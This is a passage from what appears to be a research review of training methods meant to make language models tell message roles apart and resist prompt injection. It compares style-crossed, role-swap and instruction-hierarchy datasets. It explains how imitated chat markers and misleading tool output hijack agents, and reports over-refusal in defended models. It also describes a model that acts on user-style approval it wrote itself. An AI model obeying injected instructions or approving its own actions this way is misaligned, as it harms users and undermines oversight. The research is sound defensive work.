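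The models' low scores before training are also weak evidence of role confusion. Qwen gave exactly the right output for only 19.8% of the pairs, but in about 81% of the failures that Chen and colleagues analysed, it named the correct task and then got the text operation wrong. Gemma started higher, at 42.3%, and just over half of its failures involved not recognising both tasks or the text they applied to, which looks more like the problem that role swaps should fix.

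In a few cases, models trained only on conflicts did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests that they had become too defensive. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the trained models.

### Whether fixing shortcuts is endless

*The Illusion of Role Separation* argues that developers who fix shortcuts with more data will never finish, because new ones "will likely emerge in any training setup". The summary for general readers more firmly calls new shortcuts inevitable.

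The experiments support a weaker claim. In each of two rounds, the added data reduced the model's use of a shortcut, and the researchers report no third shortcut. The second shortcut may not have been new. The system message came first in all the original examples, so the model may have used position from the beginning, with task type as the more obvious problem.

Other defences have also produced shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that fine-tuned models rejected harmless passages because they came late in the prompt or contained a string common in attacks. The models also did worse on harmless prompts about topics missing from the training data.

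*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) examined a training recipe that always put simulated attacks at the end of the untrusted text. Models learned to ignore the last instruction they saw, which in an agent's conversation is often the user's real request. Llama-3.3-70B trained this way completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, but 84.5% when about half of the simulated attacks were at the beginning instead. The success rate of attacks in that test rose only from 0 to 1.9%. The earlier zero was partly due to empty replies, since an agent that returns nothing is hard to hijack. The simulated attacks were still always at the beginning or end of the text, so it would be useful to test attacks in the middle.

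The researchers are right in principle that no finite dataset can exclude every wrong rule. Role swaps, for example, contain no imitated message boundaries, the cue that misled Edelman and colleagues' models after training on crossed content. But a model will not necessarily learn a wrong rule just because the data permit it, and developers may be able to cover the few cues that matter most. The position gap has the same limitation as added data, since the researchers tested it only against the two shortcuts they already knew about.

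### What moved along with the task

Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were small even in 2024, and larger models with more role training may behave differently before fine-tuning. The experiments also covered only two roles, with one system message and one user message in each conversation, so they did not test how well an agent keeps track of tool output, its own reasoning and several user turns.

The main uncertainty for style-crossed data is how much of the improvement, if any, came from style. Moving a system instruction into a user message also moves its wording and tone, so the swaps weakened any link between style and role as well as the link between task type and role. The grammar-check failure suggests that task type mattered most, but the researchers never changed a message's style while keeping its task fixed, so their results can't separate the two effects.

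## Experiments that train on messages in another role's style

Edelman and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of style than the role-swap experiments do. They trained models on messages with one role's tag and another role's content, first in a toy setting where content consists only of word frequencies, then with a large language model.

### A toy version of chat training

The toy conversations consist of meaningless tokens. User messages, tool messages, the model's replies to users, and its replies to tools each have their own probability distribution over these tokens. Edelman and colleagues drew each distribution at random, so each kind of message has its own common and rare tokens. Every token in a message is drawn independently, so a message's style is just how often each token appears in it. Style crossing works perfectly here, because the messages have no meaning to distort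 and no rewriter leaves traces in them.

Replies to users and replies to tools tend to contain different tokens, so the model must identify the previous sender to predict its own reply well. A conversation can hold about seven messages of average length.

The model is a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. Edelman and colleagues trained 64 copies from different random starting points, in three phases that imitate the training of a real chat model.

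| Phase | Steps | Conversations | Text that counts toward the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 | 90% without labels or boundaries, 10% with role words and imitated markers | Everything |
| Instruction tuning | 200 | Genuine special tokens, every message in its own role's style | The model's replies |
| Crossed training | 400 | Genuine special tokens, with crossed messages in half of the conversations | The model's replies |

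The imitated markers in pretraining represent the typed speaker labels in web text. In the last phase, tool messages are written in the user's style and user messages in the tool's style, while the replies still follow each message's true role. Style carries no information about role in that phase if the swap covers every user and tool message in half of the conversations, but remains slightly informative if it covers only some of them.

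Edelman and colleagues scored the model by comparing its next-token probabilities with the two reply distributions, counting a prediction as correct if it was closer to the right distribution. They tested the model on clean conversations and the three kinds of misleading ones described earlier: content-only, structure-only and combined. The paper plots the accuracies as curves and describes them in words.

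| Test | After instruction tuning | After crossed training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Almost always right | Mostly right |
| Content-only | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Structure-only | Almost always right | Mostly wrong |
| Combined | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong, with a slight improvement |

Transformers with three layers gave similar results, as did tests in which only tool messages contained the misleading cues.

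### Why resistance to imitated boundaries collapsed

The content-only results show that training on crossed data stopped the model from relying on the words of a message, as intended. Before this training, it had relied on them almost completely.

After instruction tuning, the model probably couldn't tell real boundaries from imitated ones. It resisted imitated boundaries in the structure-only test because it ignored all boundaries. Once crossed training made it use boundaries, it could mistake an imitated one for a real one, so its results worsened. The combined test supports this reading. The model failed that test both before and after crossed training, first because of the misleading words and then because of the imitated boundary. Crossed data therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can include both cues.

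Edelman and colleagues also examined which earlier tokens the model attends to when it starts a reply. After instruction tuning, nearly all the attention goes to nearby content. After crossed training, it goes to the most recent role word that appears to start a message, whether the marker before it is genuine or imitated. These patterns are averages over all 64 models, and many individual models show similar patterns. Attention patterns alone are weak evidence of how a network reaches an answer, but here they are consistent with its answers on all four tests.

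Pretraining probably explains why the model learned this rule instead of the correct one. In the labelled tenth of the pretraining data, a role word after an imitated marker always gave the true sender. Neither later phase contained imitated markers, so neither provided evidence against the rule. As the formal construction shows, the loss on such data can't favour the correct rule over the careless one.

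The toy setting may exaggerate the problem because the imitated markers in its pretraining data are always reliable, whereas speaker labels in web text vary in reliability. Training the same model with some misleading labels in its pretraining data would show how much this difference matters.

The toy may also exaggerate how easily crossed data can overcome a model's reliance on style. Its crossed phase has 400 steps, almost as many as the 500 in its pretraining, whereas fine-tuning a real model takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in pretraining. charlescye, a co-author of the role-probe research by Ye and colleagues, suspects that models inherit much of their role behaviour from pretraining and that cues learned then are hard to override later. The toy's pretraining is too short to settle whether this is true.

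### Asking models who sent a passage

To find out which cues real models use, Edelman and colleagues designed a test called "Who said what". They give a model a finished conversation and pick a few words that occur in it exactly once. A final user message then asks whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They compare the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next token.

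One version of the test has misleading content but no misleading structure. The researchers paste the contents of several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation into a single message, without markers between them. They then ask the model for the role of a passage in the middle that originally came from a different role. A model that relies on the genuine tags will give the role of the message that now contains the passage, while one that relies on content will give the original sender's role. The pasted text keeps its subject, purpose and order as well as its style, so this version measures reliance on content cues in general, not just on style.

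In the other version, every message is random web text, so the words don't indicate who sent it, and one message contains imitated markers with a false role word. Edelman and colleagues tried a range of imitations on each model and reported the most effective.

The results differed greatly between models. Imitated structure affected Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitated structure, even though the researchers had chosen the imitation that worked best against it. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, got every case of both kinds wrong.

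Across all the models, those that resisted one cue better tended to resist the other worse. Edelman and colleagues caution that this relation is probably weaker than it looks, because the results depend on the exact wording of the question. The model families that Laddha and colleagues tested also differed in which of two conflicting instructions they followed.

Gemini 3.6 Flash resembles the toy model after crossed training. This may mean Google trained it on misleading content without imitated boundaries, but other kinds of training could produce the same pattern.

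Zhan and colleagues compared several models before and after instruction tuning, and in every pair the tuning strengthened the preference for genuine special tokens over typed imitations. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to move real models, unlike the toy, some way towards the correct rule without any misleading examples.

The preference doesn't always protect a model that reasons before it acts. Genuine markers made little difference to Qwen3-8B because the model could infer from a typed marker's text that a new turn seemed to have begun. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed its reasoning, the difference grew from 8 percentage points to 50. So even if crossed data gave a model an accurate internal representation of role, its reasoning might still lead it to identify the wrong sender.

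### Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against one cue at a time

Qwen3.5-27B failed both versions of the test completely, so it is a good model for checking whether training against one cue helps with the other. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained one copy on conversations with misleading content and the other on conversations with imitated markers, and kept everything else the same.

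The conversations came from short agent tasks involving bank accounts, calendars, documents, email and climate control. In each task, the model read a tool result and then took an action. The misleading text was inside the tool result, and the training questions were about who had sent a passage. The training data contained three formats of misleading content and four formats of imitated markers.

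The test question was worded differently from the three training questions, and the test conversations came from two task areas that were not in the training data. The misleading formats were also new: two had misleading content, one imitated Qwen's own markers, and six imitated other markers. The table shows how often each model identified the sender correctly.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitated markers |
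|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against either cue reduced the failure rate on that cue to zero, including in formats and task areas absent from training, but barely reduced failures on the other cue. The 95% confidence intervals for the zero rates extend only to 2.0% for misleading content and 3.8% for imitations of Qwen's own markers.

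The 36.2% is an average over six formats, and the improvement was limited to a few of them. It is better than 0%, but random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score 50%. The content-trained model made no progress on Qwen's own markers, which are the ones an attacker would be most likely to imitate.

The result confirms only part of what the toy experiment found. In the toy experiment, crossed training made the model worse at handling imitated boundaries. Qwen already got all of those cases wrong before crossed training, so it couldn't get worse, and it improved on some formats. The Qwen experiment is therefore good evidence that resistance to one cue doesn't transfer to the other, but it doesn't show that crossed data makes a large model more vulnerable than before.

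Each fine-tuned model may also have learned something narrower than its perfect score suggests. The model trained on imitated markers may have learned to label any text near a marker as a tool result, a rule that fails on pasted chat logs. That rule would earn a perfect score on imitated markers but would not help with misleading content, which has no markers. The content-trained model apparently never saw users who write like tools, because the misleading text was always in tool results. The toy experiment crossed the styles in both directions, so it is the better example to follow when building a training set.

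### Correct answers and safe actions

A model that correctly says who sent a passage may still obey the instructions in it. Qwen was fine-tuned to answer questions about senders, but an agent has to take the sender's role into account without being asked. Edelman and colleagues report no tests of the fine-tuned models as agents.

Models without this fine-tuning do seem to act in line with their answers about who sent a passage. When the researchers put misleading text in tool output, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B misidentified the text's sender if and only if the text had misled them into acting on it.

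Misleading cues also change what released models do. In one agent test, Edelman and colleagues combined misleading content with imitated structure. They drew the user's task and the attacker's from the same pool so that the attacker's request was no more suspicious than the user's. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carried out the attacker's task in 98.5 to 100% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 72.5%.

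A model might refuse some of the attacker's tasks in AgentDojo no matter who asked, so the researchers also had the genuine user request them. GPT-5.4 completed 49.8% of them when the user asked and 47.8% when they came from a tool result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 34.8% and 22.0% respectively, so it retained some ability to tell user requests from instructions in tool results. The set-up favoured the attacker, who could insert any text except genuine special tokens.

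Training on the questions themselves could break the connection between a model's answers and its actions. The tests of detection methods showed that attack text can already do this in released models.

*Represented but misread* (2026) studies a related question and suggests how this could happen. It examines how post-training, the stages of training after pretraining, affects a model's judgements about who wrote a text. Post-training had little effect on probes that read authorship from the model's activations on the text itself. It had a much larger effect on the activations after the text, where the model forms its answer. When the researchers copied these later activations from one version of a model into the other, from the middle layers onward, the difference in judgement transferred too.

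If fine-tuning on questions about senders works the same way, Qwen could answer those questions better without changing how it represents tool text. The training would then not help an agent that nobody asks about senders. Researchers could check this with role probes. Edelman and colleagues had already built some for Qwen3.5-27B, but don't report applying them to the fine-tuned versions.

### Training against both cues at once

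Edelman and colleagues did not train a model on both cues together. Qwen learned each cue without getting worse on clean conversations, so joint training would probably succeed on new examples of both kinds. Testing whether the model had learned the correct rule or only two separate exceptions would be more informative, and would require the held-out cue types and harmless cases described earlier.

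The researchers accept that future training sets with misleading examples of both kinds may solve the problem entirely. But they consider the approach brittle, because training on every known attack doesn't guarantee that the model has learned a robust rule.

An older experiment comes fairly close to joint training. *StruQ* (2024) describes a defence that fine-tunes a model on prompts with separate fields for instructions and data. In one comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-7B on several versions of the same dataset. They left half of the examples unchanged and altered the data field in the rest, for example by inserting an instruction from another training example. The correct response still answered the genuine instruction. The inserted instructions came from the same source as the genuine ones, so the model couldn't tell them apart by wording. In another version, the researchers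 also put imitation field markers before the inserted instruction.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The last column gives the strongest of six attacks, some of which are not in the table.

| Training data | Misplaced instruction | Imitated markers | Imitated markers with other techniques | Strongest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered examples | 6% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
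| Misplaced instructions | 0% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Imitated markers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on both gave the best result, and the score on a general helpfulness test fell only from 67.2% to 66.0%. But the advantage over training on imitated markers alone is small. With 208 test prompts, 3% is about six successful attacks.

In *StruQ*, training on misplaced instructions alone also helped much more against imitated markers than training on misleading content did in Qwen. But the two experiments measured different things. *StruQ* counted how often the model obeyed an inserted instruction, which a model can avoid doing by ignoring instructions in the data field, without keeping track of senders. Every training example with imitated markers also contained a misplaced instruction, so *StruQ* did not test training on the markers alone.

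In another version of the dataset, the researchers replaced the genuine markers with false ones and taught the model to reply that the markers were invalid. This made the model worse. The strongest attack succeeded 70% of the time, helpfulness fell to 60.3%, and the model rejected some ordinary prompts. No example contained both genuine and false markers, so the model didn't have to choose between them. The examples also taught the model to refuse, when it should still treat a message containing false markers as coming from its actual sender.

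Even with both kinds of example, the model did not learn a fully general rule. The complete defence also used special tokens and a filter that removed imitated markers from the data. It reduced the success rate of most hand-written attacks to zero, but an automated search for effective text still succeeded 58% of the time.

### The missing test of full style crossing

No published study appears to have trained a large model on every combination of style and role and then measured how the model represents roles. Several studies have done part of this.

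Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, argue that training examples should make the source of a text, rather than its content, determine the right behaviour, and that existing datasets don't do this. They built 60,200 examples, about 24,000 of which contain a command in text labelled as untrusted. The model must ignore the command and complete the original task. Each of these examples has a harmless counterpart with the same context and response but no command.

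This dataset doesn't fully achieve its purpose, because the same command never appears under a trusted label with a response that obeys it. A model could therefore learn to ignore such commands from their wording alone, without using the label. Zhang and colleagues also changed the model's architecture to add source labels, so the results for the complete system don't show how much the data contributed.

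Other researchers have crossed form with role to test models rather than train them. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) uses commands that are either instructions to carry out or material to process, and presents each kind with and without quotation marks. Sixty commands and six sets of paraphrases gave 1,440 prompts for each of two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained a classifier on the models' activations with one pairing of function and format, then tested it with the pairing reversed. It still separated instructions from data with an AUC of about 0.92, compared with 0.51 for a classifier that used only surface features.

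These models therefore already represent the difference between an instruction and quoted material independently of quotation marks. This doesn't show that they can recognise a role in any style, because both kinds of text were inside a user message, so the tags never differed, and quotation marks are a much smaller change than a new register. Still, the reversed pairing would be a good test for a model trained on crossed data. Balp-Straffon and colleagues have a similar grid for conflicting instructions, with five phrasings of the system's instruction and five of the user's.

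A direct experiment would need at least three versions of one training set. The first would keep the original messages. The second would have every message rewritten in its own role's usual style, to isolate the effect of rewriting. The third would have every message rewritten in a style drawn at random. Fine-tuning the same model on each version would show whether the third improves role probes and agent behaviour on styles absent from training. Adding imitated boundaries to half of each set would show whether the two kinds of data work better together.

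Such an experiment should also check whether the model still trusts the roles it should. charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks teaches models to distrust their own reasoning and to give less weight to roles in general. Crossed data could have the same effect if reasoning-like text in unusual places were nearly always false or irrelevant. The test set should therefore include problems in which the model's genuine reasoning is written in an unfamiliar style, to check whether the model still uses the conclusions of that reasoning.

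## Evidence from prompt-injection and instruction-hierarchy training sets

Since 2024, developers have trained models to resist prompt injection using examples in which a command appears in a low-authority message. These examples cross style and role in only one direction. A tool message reads like a user's request, which the model should ignore, but no user message reads like tool output. The datasets also differ in where they put the commands and how they word them, so comparing the trained models gives some idea of which cues a model learns when developers leave them in the data.

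### Where the early datasets put instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of synthetic example. For compatible instructions, a language model wrote a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into pieces. The researchers put the pieces in messages of different rank and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as if the system message had contained the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed.

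A model could do well on examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions without reading the tags. The response to a compatible instruction is the same whichever message contains it, so the tag doesn't help predict the response. Conflicting instructions occur only in lower-ranking messages, so a model could learn to recognise them by whether their wording or purpose looks hostile.

The web-browsing examples depend more on the tag. An attacker model inserted instructions into search results, including mild requests that a user might well have made. But Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in tool output as one to ignore. No example showed a user asking the assistant to follow the steps in a file.

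Robustness rose by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% against kinds of attack absent from the training data. The model had therefore learned more than a list of known attacks, but it had not necessarily learned to use the tags. In the experiment described earlier, other researchers trained GPT-3.5 on similar data, and it refused overrides from both the user and the operator.

*SecAlign* (2024), like StruQ, inserts an instruction from one training example into the data of another, but it trains on pairs of responses. This training makes a response to the genuine instruction more probable relative to a response to the inserted one. The inserted instruction always came at the end of the data until *Meta-SecAlign* revised the method.

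That leaves a correlation between appearing late and being an attack. Researchers' common criticism that such datasets rely on stock attack phrases applies less to StruQ and SecAlign. About 90% of SecAlign's examples insert an ordinary, harmless request unchanged, and the rest imitate turns of a conversation. The correct response to an instruction in the data field is always to ignore it.

### Harmless tests of position, trigger words and topic

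*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026) uses attack-free prompts to test for such correlations. The researchers tested Llama-3 and Mistral models before and after tuning with StruQ or SecAlign. They also tested five filters, separate classifiers that screen a prompt before the model receives it.

The position test puts two unrelated questions from the same benchmark into one prompt. The table shows the results for 1,204 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

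| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

All four tuned models still answered almost every first question, so they had not simply become more cautious. On 100 harder science questions, they refused the second question 20 to 68 percentage points more often than the first.

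The researchers then put five questions in each prompt. The later a question came, the more often the StruQ-tuned Mistral refused to answer it. The model seems to have learned to treat text as more suspect the further it is from the start. If it had learned to ignore only the last instruction, it would have answered the second, third and fourth questions normally.

The evidence on trigger words is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers added words typical of attacks to 113 harmless prompts. Llama-3 refused 7% of these before tuning, 12% after StruQ and 16% after SecAlign. Mistral's rates were 3%, 15% and 0%. The largest increase, Mistral's after StruQ, is about 14 prompts.

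Two of the filters reacted much more strongly, refusing 14% and 9% of ordinary harmless prompts but 54% and 59% of the prompts with trigger words. The paper also reports jumps of 40 to 50 points for the tuned models, but its figures show them only for these two filters. Deleting the trigger words from the same prompts lowered refusal rates by 30 points for one filter and 11 for the other, so the words explain only part of the difference.

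The difference between tuned models and filters plausibly comes from their training data. Developers train filters on collections full of real attacks, in which certain words predict an attack. StruQ and SecAlign mostly insert ordinary requests, so wording predicts little, and the models relied on position instead.

The topic test is the least convincing of the three. The researchers averaged accuracy over MMLU, the science questions and a mathematics competition on which every model scored zero. The average fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama-3 with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. They concluded that the defences generalise poorly to topics missing from their training data, but they did not test familiar topics for comparison.

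Most of these averages also match the results from the two-question prompts when both positions are counted, so refusals of second questions probably account for much of the drop. On first questions alone, the tuned models scored only about 3 to 7 points below the original models.

These refusals support the earlier advice to put harmless crossed messages in the dataset. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* recommends adding harmless examples that resemble attacks, but the researchers did not train a model on any.

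### Harmless look-alikes and the cost of over-refusal

Over-refusal, where a model rejects requests it should carry out, has been a known drawback of this training from the start. Wallace and colleagues' model followed most compatible instructions nearly as well as the baseline, but it did worse on innocent questions about the system message and on harmless requests worded like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to solve the problem.

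An OpenAI experiment from March 2026 shows how much the right data can help. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on their dataset, IH-Challenge, using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and the successful ones become more likely. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, a short program that checks the response, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. During training, another model tries different messages in that slot on the current version of GPT-5-Mini until one causes a mistake.

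One of the four groups of tasks contains harmless look-alikes, requests that seem forbidden but that the system message permits, for instance by stating that a password isn't confidential. Refusing one counts as a failure. The table shows the scores when the researchers left out groups of tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

| Training tasks | Resistance to conflicting instructions | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
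|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| No look-alikes | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| No look-alikes and no single-rule tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

A developer who measured only resistance would have chosen the model trained without the look-alikes, which resisted conflicting instructions slightly more often but was much less useful.

More surprisingly, the last row shows that removing the single-rule tasks as well restored most of the lost helpfulness. Some of these tasks are simple, such as guarding a password, which a model can do by refusing whenever a password appears. The look-alikes seem to be needed mainly to counteract these easy tasks. For crossed data, this suggests making harmless versions specifically of the examples where the right response is to do nothing.

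The look-alikes teach a model to check what the operator has permitted, not the tag. The same kind of request always appears in a lower-ranking message, and the response differs because the system message has changed. Guo and colleagues also confined conflicting instructions to lower-ranking messages, since the checking programs might otherwise give wrong results. Attempts to override a rule are therefore always low-ranking in this dataset, so a model could recognise them by their content rather than their tag.

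Still, the training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal test of prompt injection against agents, the score rose from 0.44 to 1.00, but on a public test it rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Over-refusal hardly changed on tasks from the online game Tensor Trust. In ordinary chat, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

The trained model resisted conflicting instructions much better than the original, but not completely. People who could revise their attacks after each failure succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original. An attacker model trained against the trained model also became steadily more successful.

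Another 2026 dataset shows how a single formatting decision can bring a shortcut back. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) describes 43,380 examples, about 29% of them without a conflict. The researchers assigned instructions to levels of authority at random, which helps separate content from role, but they wrapped everything at the tool level in XML or JSON. A model trained on these examples can recognise tool text by its format, and the data has no plain-prose tool outputs to correct this.

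### Commands as material to work on

A model that has learned to avoid commands in data may be unable to work with them, for example when a user wants a list of instructions translated. *Meta-SecAlign* tests this by asking Llama-3.3-70B, before and after training on inserted commands, to rewrite imperative sentences without carrying them out. The original model gave a correct paraphrase 19.8% of the time and the trained one 78.9%. The training made the model better at treating a command as text, which a general suspicion of commands would not do.

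The trained model also resisted commands scattered through the middle of news articles, although its training examples had commands only at the beginning or end of the data. The success rate of these attacks fell from 52.9% to 0%. But the model remained vulnerable to an automated search for effective attack text, which succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% against the original model.

The researchers also found that the source of the target responses matters, even when the inputs are the same. They compared responses from the model itself before training, the old OpenAI model text-davinci-003, and GPT-5.

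| Source of the target responses | Agent tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded in an instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 84.5% | 4.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5 is by far the strongest of the three models, so quality can't explain why training on its responses gave worse results than training on the fine-tuned model's own responses. *Meta-SecAlign* attributes the difference to style. When the target responses come from another model, the fine-tuned model partly learns to imitate that model's style.

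Developers of style-crossed data could use the same method by having the model answer the original message, then using that answer as the target for the rewritten version under the same tag. This would keep the assistant's voice constant while the style of the incoming message changes. The evidence comes from one model, and the three other models the researchers trained did not show its large gain on agent tasks.

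### Which kinds of conflict generalise

Chen and colleagues, whose study of swapped text operations was described earlier, also tested whether a new kind of conflict adds anything to existing data. They divided a task into goals and constraints. In a request to summarise a paper in three bullet points, the summary is the goal and the number of bullet points is a constraint. The hierarchy datasets IH-Challenge, from OpenAI, and HieraSuite, from NVIDIA, both contain conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but not between two goals.

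The researchers trained three versions each of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B, one on the 9,544 goal–goal pairs, one on 6,306 HieraSuite pairs, and one on all 15,850. Of the HieraSuite pairs, 4,804 set a constraint against a goal and 1,502 set two constraints against each other. The goal–goal pairs alone gave the gains reported earlier. Adding them to the HieraSuite pairs raised the same measure by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma. Scores rose in all ten test categories for Qwen and in nine for Gemma. Average performance on tasks without a conflict fell by 0.2 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma. In one test, a product description contained an instruction for a shopping agent to search for something unrelated. The Qwen model trained only on HieraSuite pairs ran the search, while the one trained on all pairs finished the user's task without it.

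The extra pairs helped, but the type of conflict may not be the reason. The model trained on all pairs had two and a half times as many examples as the one trained on HieraSuite alone, and no model was trained with 9,544 extra constraint conflicts for comparison.

The pairs also contain a cue that the swap does not remove. System instructions always ask for an operation on "the user message", and user instructions always ask for one on "the system message". A model could therefore choose correctly in every pair by following whichever instruction mentions the user message. This shortcut can't explain the gains on the benchmarks, where it would help little because instructions are seldom worded that way. A developer could easily remove the cue by writing "the other message" in both roles.

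All 99 instructions behind these pairs are in the same terse, technical style, whichever role they appear in. Style therefore gives no information about role, but it is never misleading either. The experiment shows that models can learn which instruction to follow when style is uninformative, but not that they would still do so when a tool message sounds exactly like the user.

Training on one pair of roles does not always help much with another. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset of instruction conflicts that contains no tool messages. Qwen3-8B, which already had a prompt explaining the hierarchy, handled 33.3% of tool conflicts correctly before training on this dataset and 38.7% afterwards. It got 84.2% of tool tasks right when there was no conflict. Crossed data should probably include every role that will appear in the model's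 input.

### Matching the register of safety data

None of the datasets above changes the register of a message while keeping everything else the same. Xiao and colleagues did this for a different decision, whether to refuse a harmful request. They compared 2,134 harmful requests with and without a phrase asking for a particular style, such as a list. Adding the phrase made 32 of 36 released models comply more often, although it was unrelated to the harm.

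Fine-tuning on harmless requests in one style makes this worse because the model learns to associate the style with compliance. A method called SafeStyle is meant to break this association. It adds 50 harmful requests with refusals to 10,000 harmless examples, all in the same style.

The table shows, in percentage points, how fine-tuning changed the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. The test requests were in the style of the fine-tuning data.

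| Style of the fine-tuning data | No refusals added | Refusals in their original styles | Refusals in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |

Refusals in their original styles prevented the damage for lists but not for the other three. Refusals in a matching style prevented it in every case. This is good evidence that the register of a few examples affects what a model learns, independently of their subject.

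The effect doesn't depend on exact words. After fine-tuning on requests for lists, the model also complied more with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The increase was considerably smaller when the wording overlapped but the style didn't. Crossed data should therefore teach a model to disregard a whole register, and deleting a few telltale phrases would not be enough.

It is surprising that 50 examples were enough, because they barely weakened the correlation between style and compliance. In the final training set, a list request still gets a helpful answer 99.5% of the time. They were probably enough because the original model already refused most harmful requests, and the examples only had to stop it from unlearning this. A similarly small number of crossed messages might preserve a model's use of role tags during later fine-tuning. Teaching the tag rule to a model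 that mostly ignores it would probably take many more.

Matching the style of refusals offers little extra protection for other styles. When the researchers fine-tuned on news stories or legal documents and tested across a range of styles, matched refusals reduced compliance by about 1.5 points and ordinary refusals by about 1 point. The analogy with roles is also limited, because every request in these experiments came from the user, so the model never had to work out who was speaking.

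### When suspicion of a style passes for role recognition

A model can resist an attack because the text sounds wrong, without using the role tag. Ye and colleagues suspect that this is how the newest closed models resist imitated reasoning. They make this observation in a note without measuring it, and a model that comments on a passage's style might also be using the tag. The possibility still matters for judging any training set, because a model that relies on style and one that relies on the tag would give the same result on a poor imitation.

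| Passage | Model that uses the tag | Model that distrusts an unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning, usual style | Relies on it | Relies on it |
| Its own reasoning, unfamiliar style | Relies on it | Discounts it |
| Poor imitation in a user message | Treats it as the user's claim | Discounts it |
| Close imitation in a user message | Treats it as the user's claim | Relies on it |

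Tests that use a fixed set of imitations may cover only the third row, particularly once a new model reasons in a different style from the one the attackers copied. Testing the second and fourth rows would reveal the difference, and the earlier suggestion of testing with reworded reasoning covers the second row without any attack.

Results on prompt injection in general suggest that much apparent robustness comes from recognising the wording of known attacks. Ye and colleagues point out that leading models of late 2025 scored almost perfectly on standard collections of attacks, while skilled people who adapted their attacks succeeded nearly every time. Models that relied on familiar wording would show this pattern.

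Ye and colleagues describe a known fault in Claude models, which sometimes write something in the assistant role that sounds like a user's command and later act on it as if the user had given it. An agent could approve its own actions this way. A dataset of attacks would not prepare a model for this fault, because the model writes the text itself and there is no attacker or hostile wording to suspect. A crossed example could, by putting a sentence of user-style approval in an earlier, masked assistant turn and training the model to ask the real user for permission.

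Bolliger and Jäger include a control that could help separate the two explanations. Their evaluation suite of about 1,750 cases contains conflicts between levels of authority and plain-text versions of the same scenarios with all role markers removed. A model that depends on the markers should do much worse on the plain versions, while one that has only learned to distrust certain wording should do about equally well on both.

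## Comparison with changes to how roles are encoded

Style-crossed data leaves the role tag unchanged and trains the model to rely on it. The main alternative is to change the tag, so that the software attaches a role signal to every token instead of only marking where each message begins. The signal isn't part of the text, so nobody can forge it by typing. The gap in position numbers described earlier is one example.

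Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that ordinary tags put role information on only a few tokens, so the signal is likely to fade in a long task such as summarising a novel. A signal on every token might also help with imitated boundaries, which crossed data does not solve, because an imitated user tag on a web page would still have the web page's signal.

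A model given a new role signal still has to learn what the signal means. If a study changes both the encoding and the training data, it can't show which change helped. The most useful comparisons are between two models trained on the same data, only one of which receives the new signal.

### A learned vector for each role

Wu and colleagues add a second vector to each token's embedding before the model's first layer. This segment embedding depends only on the role:

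$$x_t = e(w_t) + s(r_t)$$

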